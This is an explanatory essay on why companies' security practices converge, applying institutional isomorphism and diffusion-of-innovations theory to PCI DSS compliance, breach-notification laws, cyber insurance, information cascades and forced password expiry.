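# How security norms spread among companies: institutional isomorphism and the diffusion of innovations

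## Why companies' security practices become alike

Institutional isomorphism and the diffusion of innovations are two theories from sociology about why organizations adopt the same practices. Institutional isomorphism is about the forces that make organizations alike, and diffusion theory is about how fast a practice spreads and in what order people or organizations adopt it. The early evidence came from city governments, publishers and corn farmers, but both theories are also relevant to computer security, where companies often resemble one another more than their circumstances seem to require.

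A regional bank, a chain of dental clinics and a manufacturer of irrigation pumps have different owners, customers and things to lose in a break-in. Yet each probably has a chief security officer (perhaps under another title), a written password policy, an annual audit by an outside firm, and an address where the public can report flaws in the company's software. Few such companies could show that each of these measures pays for itself. Serious breaches are rare for any single company, so a year without one is weak evidence that the audit prevented anything.

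Each item on that list is a *security norm*, a security practice that others in a company's field expect it to follow, whether or not a law requires it. *Adoption* is one company taking up the practice, for example by writing the policy or appointing the officer. *Diffusion* is the spread of a practice through a population of possible adopters over time. Adopting a norm may protect a company against intruders, and it may also give the company *legitimacy*, the standing an organization has when others regard its conduct as proper by shared standards. For example, a supplier with an audit report gets through a customer's purchasing review more easily than an equally secure supplier without one. Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organizations adopt some of their formal structure to gain legitimacy.

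### From Weber's cage to the question of 1983

The German sociologist Max Weber ended *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* with an image of the economic order as a cloak that modern people can no longer take off. English readers know this image as the "iron cage", but Baehr (2001), in *The "Iron Cage" and the "Shell as Hard as Steel"*, credits that phrase to the translator, Talcott Parsons. Weber had written of a shell as hard as steel. Baehr thinks the difference matters because a shell suggests that capitalism has made a new kind of being, whereas a cage confines people without changing their powers.

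Weber considered market competition the main cause of bureaucracy, because capitalist firms needed administration that worked precisely, without interruption and as fast as possible. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the American sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that the state and the professions had since replaced the market as the main causes, and that organizations were becoming more alike without necessarily becoming more efficient.

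DiMaggio and Powell were young colleagues at Yale. According to Harrison (2024), *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, Powell used to see brightly dressed students rush into the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms and come out in white shirts and navy jackets. Both had also seen organizations become more alike in their research. DiMaggio had studied New England performance venues, which in the mid-nineteenth century offered minstrel shows alongside readings from Shakespeare and later split into popular and elite houses. Powell had studied book publishing, where family firms that published a bit of everything turned into a few standard types of house as large corporations bought them.

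Most organization theory of the time tried to explain variety. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman had opened a well-known 1977 article by asking why there are so many kinds of organizations. DiMaggio and Powell asked instead why there is so much sameness. Forty years later, Powell (2023) imagined in a Bergen lecture, *The Iron Cage Revisited*, how he and DiMaggio would referee their article today. He answered the idea that there are few kinds of organizations with "Give us a break!", though he allowed that it made a catchy hook. The open problems he listed included things that never become standard. Sameness can be overstated in security too, since two companies with nearly identical password policies may run quite different networks.

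### The organizational field

DiMaggio and Powell's claim that organizations become alike is about organizations in the same *organizational field*. A field consists of the organizations that together form a recognized area of activity, including producers, suppliers, customers, regulators and professional bodies. It is wider than an industry. A bank's field, for example, includes the examiner who inspects it and the vendor of its firewall as well as other banks.

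Organizations in a field can become alike without dealing with each other directly. DiMaggio and Powell distinguished connectedness, meaning direct dealings such as contracts, shared membership of an association or staff moving between employers, from structural equivalence, meaning similar ties to the same third parties. Structural equivalence helps explain why the bank and the pump manufacturer have similar security practices, although they have no dealings with each other and their products would place them in different fields. If both fill in the same insurer's questionnaire, buy audits from the same few firms and hire security staff with the same certificates, they have similar ties to the same outsiders, who can ask the same things of both.

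Whether the companies in question really form a field is something to find out case by case, since DiMaggio and Powell held that nobody can settle it in advance. They gave four signs that a field is taking shape:

- its members deal with one another more;
- a clear order of dominance and alliance emerges among them;
- each has more information to cope with;
- they become aware of being in a common enterprise.

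Hoffman (2017), drawing on later work, adds that members of a field share a system of meaning and deal with one another "more frequently and fatefully" than with outsiders. In this sense, companies barely form a field if they handle break-ins privately and never discuss them with each other. They come much closer when they exchange threat reports, send staff to the same conferences and know whose standards count.

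### Competition, legitimacy or the same threat

*Institutional isomorphism* is the process by which organizations in a field become alike because they seek legitimacy rather than efficiency. In *competitive isomorphism*, they become alike because market competition rewards the same features. In Hannan and Freeman's standard account of competitive isomorphism, the survivors come to look similar because ill-suited organizations fail or their managers learn what the environment rewards. In *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, Haveman and David (2008) trace the ecological and institutional schools to founding articles published in 1977 and note that their members have argued loudly ever since.

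DiMaggio and Powell thought the competitive account fitted fields with free and open competition, and perhaps the early adoption of an innovation in any field, but that it left out too much because organizations also compete for political power and legitimacy. Powell later set out the conditions more clearly in a 75-word summary of the article. If competition is fierce and selects on performance, organizations in the same niche will converge through competition alone. Otherwise, they may still converge, provided they belong to a well-structured field and face at least one institutional pressure. For many companies, security looks more like the second case. Customers can rarely judge how secure a supplier is, and a careless company can go years without suffering any consequences, so the market selects on security only weakly.

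Companies' security practices can also become alike because companies respond independently to the same threat, which neither kind of isomorphism covers. When someone finds a flaw in software that thousands of companies run, thousands of them install the fix within days, and each would do so even if no other company did.

The same practice could spread by any of these routes. Suppose nearly every payment company hires outsiders every year to try to break into its systems (a penetration test).

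| Route | Why the companies buy the test | What one would expect to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive isomorphism | Tested companies lose less to fraud and can undercut the rest | Companies that skip the test do worse, even if nobody knows that they skipped it |
| Institutional isomorphism | Customers, regulators and peers think an untested company improper | Companies that skip the test suffer once others find out, however good their security |
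| Reaction to the same threat | Each company faces the same kind of attack | Adoption follows exposure to the attack, whatever other companies do |

Real cases don't fit neatly into the table's categories. A company can lose a contract because it has no test report, so buying a test can make financial sense even if the test never stops an attack. *The Adolescence of Institutional Theory* (Scott, 1987) distinguishes technical environments, where the market rewards organizations for controlling their work effectively and efficiently, from institutional environments, where organizations must conform to rules and requirements to receive support and legitimacy. A security department works in both at once, and its budget seldom separates the spending for each.

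DiMaggio and Powell identified three sources of institutional isomorphism. *Coercive pressure* comes from the state or from organizations a company depends on. *Mimetic pressure* leads companies to copy others when they are unsure what works. *Normative pressure* comes from a profession's shared standards, which spread through training and professional networks.

They also argued that the first organizations to adopt an innovation usually want better performance, but that past some threshold, adoption brings legitimacy more than it improves results. Their main illustration was a study by the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker of civil-service reform in American cities from 1880 to 1935. At first, features such as a city's size, immigrant population and political reform movements predicted whether it would adopt the reform. Later, those features no longer predicted adoption, and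 cities of every sort adopted the reform. Scott reports the interpretation that the early cities acted in their own rational interest, while the later ones conformed to a practice that had already become legitimate.

That inference is loose, because legitimacy is not the only possible explanation for the vanishing correlation. A city's measured needs would also stop distinguishing adopters from the rest if the reform had become cheap or its benefits had become plain to everybody. DiMaggio and Powell also cite the sociologist David Knoke, who traced regional differences in municipal reform to cities imitating neighbours that had already reformed. This fits copying better than it fits each city deciding separately, though a neighbour's experience is also information about whether the reform works.

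### Hybrid corn

The study of diffusion began with a practice that clearly worked. In 1943 the rural sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross, of what is now Iowa State University, published a study of how hybrid seed corn had spread among farmers. Ryan had his research assistant, Gross, interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*. The new seed was more vigorous than the old and stood up better to drought and disease. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong (2016), it was also expensive because it could not reproduce, and farmers had to find the money for it during the Depression.

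In *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, a bulletin on the same two places, Ryan and Gross wrote that the seed left the experimental stage in about 1927 and was in almost universal use in Iowa a little over ten years later. Some farmers used it ten years or more before others. In interviews, farmers typically recalled that they first heard of the seed from salesmen but that neighbours persuaded them to try it. Some were recalling decisions made many years earlier, so the exact dates and reasons may be slightly unreliable. The broad pattern is more reliable, because later researchers found much the same with other innovations.

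Ryan and Gross added an interest in time. If two farmers both plant hybrid corn in 1940, a snapshot of that year doesn't show that one of them held out for a decade. According to Valente, their approach spread to an informal network of rural sociologists in the Midwest during the 1950s and 1960s, and then to a much larger group of scholars in other disciplines. Everett Rogers, another rural sociologist, brought the studies together in 1962 in *Diffusion of Innovations*, which gave the subject its general vocabulary, including the S-curve of cumulative adoption and the names for earlier and later adopters. By the end of the 1960s, the rural sociologists had mostly left the subject. Valente attributes this partly to a feeling that they had answered the interesting questions, and partly to farm overproduction, which left few sponsors for such research.

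### A common practice need not be a good one

The two theories partly complement each other. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling* describes institutional isomorphism as the supposed result of processes that stimulate diffusion within a field. On that view, the three pressures explain why companies converge on an annual audit, and diffusion theory explains why banks might have adopted one years before dental clinics. But a practice can spread widely without ever becoming expected, and Powell lists when that happens among the questions the 1983 article left open.

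Neither theory implies that a widespread practice works or that it doesn't, though people sometimes use "institutional isomorphism" to mean that a practice is useless. DiMaggio and Powell explicitly declined to separate technically useful changes from others, because they held that organizations in one field mostly share a similar technical base. A company's motive for adopting a practice is poor evidence of the practice's effect, and vice versa. For example, a company may start keeping offline backups only because its insurer asked, and those backups may still save it from ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) two years later.

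Ryan and Gross remarked that farmers had accepted hybrid corn extremely quickly and completely compared with many other practices that scientists had approved. Since scientists had approved the slower practices too, something besides merit determined how fast each one spread. Farmers also didn't have to infer hybrid corn's merit from its popularity, because they could plant it beside the old seed and compare the harvests.

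A company with a password policy can't observe how many breaches it would have had without one. The closest substitute is to compare breach rates between companies that follow a norm and similar companies that don't. That comparison is easiest while a practice is still uncommon. Once nearly every company has adopted it, the few that haven't are likely to differ in other ways too, such as being very small or badly run, and any of those differences could explain a gap in breach rates.

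## Coercive pressure: laws, contracts and insurers

Companies can adopt the same security practice simply because an organization they depend on insists on it. DiMaggio and Powell defined coercive pressure as the formal and informal pressure on an organization from organizations it depends on and from society's cultural expectations. Manufacturers respond to formal pressure when they install pollution controls to satisfy environmental regulations. DiMaggio and Powell illustrated informal pressure with the sociologist Ann Swidler's study of free schools, which found that the schools needed a "principal" because somebody had to negotiate with the district superintendent. A small software company may likewise appoint a security officer because its customers' purchasing forms have a line for the officer's name.

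### When a demand makes companies alike

The argument that coercive pressure makes companies alike has four premises:

1. A company depends on another organization for something it can't easily get elsewhere, such as a licence, a card terminal or its largest contract.
2. That organization demands a security practice.
3. Refusing would cost the company more than complying.
4. Other companies depend on the same organization, or on one that demands the same thing.

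If all four hold, the companies converge on the practice, even if none of them believes that it works.

The premise about cost is the one most likely to fail, because a company that refuses to comply loses nothing until somebody notices. Let *c* be the yearly cost of complying, *p* the chance that a refusal is discovered that year, and *L* the loss if it is. A company that considers only money complies when *c* < *pL*. Suppose a security programme costs $40,000 a year and the penalty for lacking one is $500,000. If inspectors catch one offender in twenty each year, the expected penalty is $25,000 and the company refuses. If they catch one in ten, the expected penalty is $50,000 and the company complies. A company can also spend less by passing the inspection and then letting the practice lapse.

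DiMaggio and Powell proposed four predictors of this kind of convergence, as hypotheses for others to test:

- **Dependence.** The more an organization depends on another, the more it will come to resemble it.
- **Centralized supply.** The resemblance will be stronger if the organization gets its resources from only a few places.
- **A field's reliance on one source.** The more a whole field relies on a single source of support, or on several similar ones, the more alike its members will be.
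- **Dealings with the state.** The more the members of a field transact with state agencies, the more alike they will be.

Taken literally, the predictions about dependence and centralized supply fit security badly. A bakery that accepts Visa cards comes to resemble other shops that accept them, not Visa itself. This fits the prediction about a field's reliance on one source.

### The payment card standard

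The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a set of security rules for organizations that handle payment card data. Its twelve main requirements range from encrypting card numbers sent over public networks to testing security regularly. The standard's force comes almost entirely from private contracts.

The card brands had a financial reason to want such a standard. According to Help Net Security's *Understanding PCI compliance fines*, customers were liable for only the first $50 of fraudulent charges, and the brands had to cover the rest. The first version came out in 2004. Two years later American Express, Discover, JCB, MasterCard and Visa launched a council to maintain it. Lumifi Cyber's *About the PCI Security Standards Council* notes that all five agreed to build the standard into their own compliance programmes. The council writes the rules but doesn't enforce them.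 Each brand decides separately which organizations must comply (PCI Security Standards Council, 2012).

The pressure reaches a shop through a chain of contracts. A shop that wants to take cards signs up with an acquiring bank, which processes its card payments, and the bank needs access to the card networks. If the shop doesn't comply, the networks can fine the bank, and the bank can fine the shop. Retail Minded, a publication for independent shopkeepers, puts the low end of the fines on banks at $5,000. The chapter *Compliance and Compliance Programmes*, from a pocket guide to the standard, also lists higher processing fees, monthly penalties while a company fixes its problems, and further fines after a breach. In the worst case the shop can no longer take cards, which would hurt many shops more than the fines.

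The shop can't escape by changing banks, because every acquiring bank depends on the same few card brands. This is centralized supply in DiMaggio and Powell's sense, and no government has to take part. Browser makers later had similar leverage over websites that did not encrypt their traffic.

The best-known figures on compliance come from the telecoms company Verizon, whose consultants carry out PCI assessments. They visit companies several months before the annual assessment to see which controls are in place. "Full compliance" means that a company has every applicable control in place at this interim visit, and the "control gap" is the average share of required controls that are missing. Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) gives both for nine years:

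| Year | Companies in full compliance | Average control gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 48.4% | 6.8% |
| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

In 2023, only one company in seven had every control in place, yet companies were missing fewer than 5% of the controls on average. Both can be true because missing a single control rules out full compliance. The standard had more than 400 test procedures, according to eWeek (2018). A company with a 99.5% chance of passing each of 400 independent checks would pass all of them only about 13% of the time.

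The year-to-year changes are less informative than they look. Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) attributes the 2020 rise mainly to a change in the mix of companies. The Asia-Pacific region went from 9.3% of the data to 23%, and 85% of its companies were fully compliant. If those shares of the data are also shares of companies, full compliance in the rest of the world rose from roughly 22% to 31%, a smaller gain than the overall one. Verizon attributes the 2023 drop to the work of moving to version 4.0 of the standard. The samples also seem to have been small, since the published percentages fit about 34 companies in 2022 and 63 in 2023. In a sample of 34, one company changes the result by about three percentage points.

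Nearly all the companies in the data had passed an earlier annual assessment, so the card brands' demand did get them to adopt the standard. Keeping the controls in place between assessments was harder. *Beyond PCI* (Breat, 2025), a presentation by a Verizon consultant, drew compliance as a curve that peaks at each assessment and falls afterwards. A company that complies only when *c* < *pL* would behave this way, because *p* is high in the week of the audit and low for the rest of the year. But controls can also lapse because systems change and nobody notices. In 2023, 90.5% of the companies fully met the requirement to encrypt card data in transit, but only 47.6% met the one on regular testing. Encryption tends to stay in place once it is set up, while companies have to keep repeating the tests.

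None of these figures shows whether the standard prevents breaches. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018), the council's chief technology officer said, when asked about falling compliance, that the standard helps companies that implement and maintain it properly. That may well be true, but breaches can hardly disprove it. If six in seven companies lack some control partway through the year, investigators will nearly always find one missing at a breached company, whether or not that gap let the intruders in.

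### Breach-notification laws

California's SB 1386, which took effect in 2003, required businesses and state agencies to tell Californians promptly when someone had acquired certain personal information about them without authorization. It didn't require companies to encrypt or test anything. Joe Simitian, the California legislator behind the bill, wrote that it would also give those responsible for databases an incentive to improve their security.

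Forty-five states had breach notification laws by the end of 2009, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) notes that every state now has one. Which state's law applies depends on where the affected customers live, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data has to notify them under California's rules. As a result, one large state could create obligations for companies across the country before most other states had passed their own laws.

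The penalties were mostly small. Arizona and Arkansas capped civil penalties at $10,000, Connecticut and Idaho at $25,000, and Florida at $500,000, while many states set no maximum. For most companies, notification letters, call centres, free credit monitoring and damage to their reputation were likely to cost more than the penalties. The evidence on reputation is mixed. In one study that Romanosky and colleagues review, share prices fell by 0.6% on the day companies disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect soon faded. In another, breached companies' sales grew over the next four quarters relative to those of companies without a breach. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a 2007 report suggesting that companies were nonetheless investing in security because of the laws.

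Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, tested whether the laws worked. They couldn't simply count breaches, because recorded breaches go up when a law forces companies to report them, even if the true number goes down. They counted consumers' complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead, by state and half-year from 2002 to 2009. Fifty states and sixteen half-years gave them 800 observations. Their method, in simplified form, was to fit this equation:

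*theft in state s at time t = αₛ + λₜ + β × (1 if the state has a law, otherwise 0) + error*

The term αₛ accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a large population of retirees, and λₜ accounts for changes that affect every state at once. β then measures how much identity theft changes when a state adopts a law, compared with states where the law hasn't changed.

They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average, and the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) cites this figure as evidence for such laws. An earlier draft gave 5.7%. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported only about 2%, from a still earlier version with data up to 2007. The estimate therefore depends a good deal on the years covered.

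The 6.1% result is only indirect evidence about companies' practices. Identity theft might fall because companies improved their security, which would be a case of companies becoming alike, or because people who received a letter froze their credit. But the study may understate the laws' effect. If the Oregon retailer tightened its security because of California's law, Oregonians benefited before Oregon had its own law, and the equation includes that benefit in the baseline. The laws also can't do much about thefts that start with a stolen wallet or stolen mail. Surveys from the period traced between 12% and 35% of identity theft to companies, although many victims didn't know the cause.

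Later researchers have not settled whether breach notification laws work. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that scholars usually treat the laws as one thing, even though they vary by state. Some states also make companies tell regulators or credit agencies, some let individuals sue, and states set different thresholds for how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone. Kesari uses synthetic controls to compare a state that adopts a law with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier identity-theft rates followed a similar path. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* still calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

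Legislators and regulators have kept tightening the rules. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, whereas SB 1386 set no fixed deadline. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of judging it material.

The European Union has gone further and prescribed security practices directly. Its NIS2 directive, which member states had to write into national law by October 2024, covers sectors such as energy, transport and health. Its list of measures includes incident handling and multi-factor authentication (proof of identity beyond a password). The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial companies since January 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements. Its requirement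 that manufacturers report flaws that attackers are exploiting applies from September 2026, and most of its other duties apply from December 2027.

NIS2 also requires companies to manage the security of their supply chains. A supplier too small for the directive to cover may therefore face much the same demands in a customer's contract.

These demands overlap a great deal. Breat's presentation matches the European rules with the card standard. Verizon reports that the new requirements in version 4.0 of that standard became compulsory after March 2025. Controls on identity, software updates and incident response recur across several rulebooks, so a payments company in Europe may face a regulator, a card brand and a banking network that all want roughly the same things. This resembles what DiMaggio and Powell described as reliance on several similar sources of support, and it is one reason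 to expect security programmes to look alike even where no single authority is in charge.

### Insurers

Cyber insurance covers some of the costs of a breach, such as investigators, lawyers and lost business. Insurers ask applicants about their security, and after heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to require specific controls, especially multi-factor authentication and backups that an intruder can't reach. A company without these might pay more, get less cover or be refused a policy.

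Insurers have less power over most companies than card brands have over shops, because a company can go without insurance. Only 47% of one large broker's clients had bought cyber insurance in 2020, up from 26% in 2016, according to a 2021 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Insurers have more power when a lender or large customer requires a company to have insurance.

Insurers also rely heavily on what applicants tell them, and may check the answers closely only after a claim. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only for the firewall. The two sides agreed to void the policy. In the inequality above,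 *L* was large but *p* was roughly the chance of an attack, so a company that thinks an attack unlikely may still claim a control it lacks.

### Whether compelled security protects as well

A company that buys a security product because it has to may choose the cheapest one that satisfies the auditor. If many companies do this, they could converge on a practice without getting much protection from it. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, looked for this effect in 2,386 American healthcare organizations, using data from 2005 to 2009. They classed an investment as proactive if the organization made it before suffering a breach, and as reactive if the organization made it in response to one.

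They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how an organization's features change its rate of failure over time:

*h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)*

Here *h₀(t)* is the baseline rate of security failures at time *t*, *x* is a feature such as proactive investment, and a negative β means organizations with the feature fail less often. Proactive investment was associated with lower failure rates. In Johnson (2013), *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*, one of the two researchers explained that it also gave more protection for the money than investment made in response to a breach.

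That comparison is about timing rather than compulsion, because an organization can react to its own breach voluntarily. Separately, Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investments improved security less under outside pressure, and they concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than involuntary ones.

That conclusion is uncertain because hospitals were not randomly assigned to invest voluntarily. A hospital that invests early without outside pressure may also have better managers and more careful staff, who would reduce breaches anyway. Outside pressure may also change which breaches get recorded. If hospitals under a disclosure law report more of their breaches, they will look less secure than equally secure hospitals elsewhere.

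Still, the result is plausible, because complying with a rule does not guarantee that data is safe. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, treated compliance and data protection as separate outcomes at 243 hospitals and found that the same security resources affected them differently. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, examined whether hospitals became safer when they attested to meeting the standards of a federal programme for electronic health records. They found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) add that hospitals under the same legal minimum differ in how far they adopt security practices for show, which affects how much they benefit from those practices.

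The main argument for compulsion is that it reaches companies that would never volunteer. A compelled hospital should therefore be compared with the same hospital without the rule, which might have done nothing, rather than with a willing one. Suppose hypothetically that 100 hospitals would each suffer one breach in a decade without a given practice. If 30 of them adopt it willingly and it prevents 40% of their breaches, it prevents 12 breaches. If a law makes all 100 adopt it and it prevents only 25% of their breaches, it prevents 25. In this example, the law prevents more breaches than voluntary adoption as long as the compelled practice is more than 12% effective, which is less than a third of the voluntary rate. It could still be a bad law if the extra protection cost too much.

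Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study also gives some support to this reply. Proactive investment had a larger benefit across whole states than at single organizations, which they read as a sign that one organization's security also protects others. A hospital deciding alone has little reason to count the benefit to its neighbours, so it will tend to spend less on security than would be best for all of them together, and a legal minimum can make up some of the difference.

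## Mimetic pressure: copying when no one knows what works

Companies can also converge on a security practice that nobody demands. Under mimetic pressure, companies that are unsure what works copy others. DiMaggio and Powell saw this as a way to find a workable answer at little expense. They gave the example of Japan's government, which in the late nineteenth century sent officials to study the courts, army and police of France and the navy and postal system of Britain.

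A company writing its first password policy is in a similar position on a smaller scale. It can't easily find out how often staff should change their passwords, so it can look up what a well-known bank requires or hire a consultant who reuses the last client's policy.

### Copying, learning and rivalry

Some copying is ordinary learning, in which a company adopts a practice after seeing what it did for others. In 2018 Google told the security journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing (messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) since early 2017, when it began to require physical security keys. A company that bought such keys after reading this was learning from Google's reported results.

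A company may also copy a rival to avoid falling behind. If one maker of password managers advertises an outside audit, another may buy one to keep its customers, even if it is already sure its software is sound.

One way to tell these motives apart is to ask what would make the company stop. The company that learned from Google would probably reconsider the keys if Google's staff started losing accounts to phishing despite using them. The maker of password managers could drop the audit once its rival did. A company under mimetic pressure would probably drop a practice when the companies it copies do, whether or not the practice works.

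A company may copy a practice because its popularity suggests that it works, which is a reasonable inference if some of the other adopters knew whether it did. Copying can also help people avoid blame. After a breach, a security officer who followed common practice can point out that everybody else does the same, while one who abandoned it has to explain why.

### Where copying should be strongest

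DiMaggio and Powell expected more copying, or faster convergence, under these conditions:

- **Uncertain links between means and ends.** An organization that can't tell which measures produce the result it wants will model itself on organizations it thinks successful.
- **Ambiguous goals.** An organization will do the same if it can't say exactly what it is trying to achieve.
- **Few visible models.** A field will converge faster if its members can see only a few alternatives.

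Security is a strong case on all of them, especially the link between means and ends, because success in security means that nothing happens. Suppose that a company without a certain control has a 5% chance of a breach each year, and that the control halves this. A company with the control then has about a 78% chance of avoiding a breach for a decade, compared with about 60% for a company without it. A decade without a breach is therefore weak evidence that the control works. To detect the difference within one year by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need roughly 900 companies with the control and 900 without. If only half of all breaches became known, the researcher would need about twice as many of each.

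Many breaches stay unknown because some companies never notice the intruder, and those that notice have reasons to keep quiet. State notification laws apply to personal information, so they generally don't cover the theft of a pump design.

The goals are ambiguous too. A security department has to keep intruders out while letting staff work, and there is no agreed standard for how much of one to give up for the other. Few models are visible, because companies rarely publish how they defend themselves, since the details could help an attacker. Outsiders mostly see official guidance, the default settings of common software and the steps required to log in.

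### The many, the prominent and the successful

In *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three rules that organizations might follow when they copy each other. Companies can follow any of these rules when copying security practices, and each can mislead them.

| Rule | Security example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the many (frequency imitation) | A clinic makes staff change passwords every 90 days because most employers do | The other employers may have been copying too |
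| Copy the prominent (trait imitation) | A regional bank rebuilds its network on a design that Google has published | Google faces different attackers and has far more engineers |
| Copy the successful (outcome imitation) | A retailer buys the backup system of a company that recovered quickly from ransomware | That company may have been lucky |

Haunschild and Miner tested the rules on 539 corporate acquisitions from 1988 to 1993. They studied which investment bank each buyer hired as an adviser, and used the premium, the amount the buyer paid above the target's market price, as the outcome. They found that all three kinds of imitation occurred independently, but that companies responded to other companies' outcomes only when these were highly salient. Uncertainty strengthened frequency imitation but only some forms of the other two. Stanford University's account of Haunschild's research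 goes further, reporting that uncertainty, such as trouble valuing the target, weakened companies' ability to learn from others' outcomes.

This is only one study of one decision, and hiring a bank is very different from choosing a firewall (a later meta-analysis pools many more studies). Still, the problem is probably worse in security. Companies can often look up the premium paid in another company's acquisition, but no comparable number exists for a password policy. If companies learn only from striking outcomes even when outcomes are on record, they have little to learn from in security except the occasional disaster or an unusual success like Google's. That leaves them to copy practices that are common or that prominent companies use. According to the research review in *Follow the leader (or not)*, executives who are unsure of an action's risks and benefits look to their peers, and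 large or high-status companies seem to attract more imitation.

### How sensible copying can settle on a poor practice

Copying what many other companies do can go wrong even if every company reasons correctly. In 1992, the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how this happens in an *information cascade*, where people who see what others chose, but not why, end up ignoring their own information. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model of herding the same year.

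Suppose a new security practice is equally likely to be good or bad. Each company examines it privately and reaches the right verdict two times in three. The companies decide one after another whether to adopt it, and each sees the earlier decisions but not the verdicts behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a company follows its own verdict.

The odds that a practice is good start at 1:1. A favourable verdict is twice as likely for a good practice as for a bad one, so it doubles those odds, and an unfavourable verdict halves them.

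1. Company A reaches a favourable verdict. The odds are 2:1, and it adopts.
2. Company B also reaches a favourable verdict. It can work out A's verdict from A's decision, so for B the odds are 4:1, and it adopts.
3. Company C reaches an unfavourable verdict. It knows that A and B both had favourable ones, so its own verdict only brings the odds down from 4:1 to 2:1. It adopts.
4. Company D learns nothing from C, because C would have adopted whatever its verdict was. D is therefore in the same position as C and adopts, and so does every company after it.

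Now suppose the practice is in fact bad. The chance that A and B both wrongly judge it good is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the chance that both rightly judge it bad is 4/9. In the remaining cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two companies start afresh. The chance that the whole field settles on the bad practice is therefore

*(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5*

If 100 companies had instead pooled their verdicts and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. The later companies had information of their own but no reason to act on it, so nobody else could see it.

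A cascade is also fragile, because it rests on two verdicts. If someone publishes one unfavourable finding, no more reliable than a single company's own verdict, the odds facing the next company fall from 4:1 to 2:1. A company whose own verdict is unfavourable is then back at 1:1 and rejects the practice. A practice that spread purely by cascade should therefore be easy to dislodge with public evidence.

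### Forced password changes

Forced password expiry, which requires users to choose a new password every set number of days, is a good test case for mimetic pressure because it spread widely before anyone measured whether it worked. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) cites a US Department of Defense guideline from April 1985 as an early source. *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, 2023) gives the two usual reasons for the rule. A stolen list of passwords might be out of date by the time an attacker got it, and an attacker who had to guess a password might not succeed before it changed.

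Password expiry gives limited protection against guessing. Suppose an attacker needs exactly a year to try every possible password. Without expiry, the attacker is certain to get in within the year. If the user picks a new random password each quarter, the attacker has a 25% chance per quarter, or about 68% over the year (1 − 0.75⁴). Daily changes would only lower this to about 63%. Adding one random lower-case letter to the password would multiply the search time by 26 and cut the chance to about 4%.

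The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidance many companies follow, gave the rule more authority. G DATA's *Changing passwords regularly damages security* (2020) traces many of the rules still in use to a 2003 NIST recommendation and reports that the recommendation's author, William Burr, has since called it outdated and even harmful. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he had found little data and had himself leaned heavily on a white paper from the mid-1980s.

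By 2010 nearly everyone in the field accepted password expiry as a basic principle, according to Zhang and colleagues, who knew of no earlier analysis of its effectiveness. Some years later, staff at the FTC still treated the practice as evidence that it worked. Lorrie Cranor, then the agency's chief technologist, asked its social media staff why they were recommending frequent changes. Slashdot's *Frequent password changes are the enemy of security, FTC technologist says* recounts that they said it must be good advice because the FTC changed its own passwords every 60 days.

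In principle, password expiry can lock out an intruder who already has a password. Zhang and colleagues tested this with passwords from 10,374 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. The university gave them 51,141 passwords in scrambled form, without the account names. After months of cracking, they had recovered at least one password that was later replaced for each of 7,752 accounts. They then wrote a program that tried small edits to an old password, such as changing a 1 to a 2 or moving the digits to the front.

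The program applied up to three edits in a row from a set of 534 and found a later password for 41% of the accounts, taking under three seconds on average for each account it broke. The success rate rose to 63% for users who had made such edits before. These figures apply to an attacker who can guess without limit, for example against a stolen encrypted file. If a login page locked after a few wrong guesses, the attacker could still break 17% of the accounts in fewer than five guesses on average. Schneier, in *Frequent Password Changes Is a Bad Security Idea*, quotes Cranor's examples of such edits: "tarheels#1" became "tArheels#1" and then "taRheels#1", or "tarheels#2".

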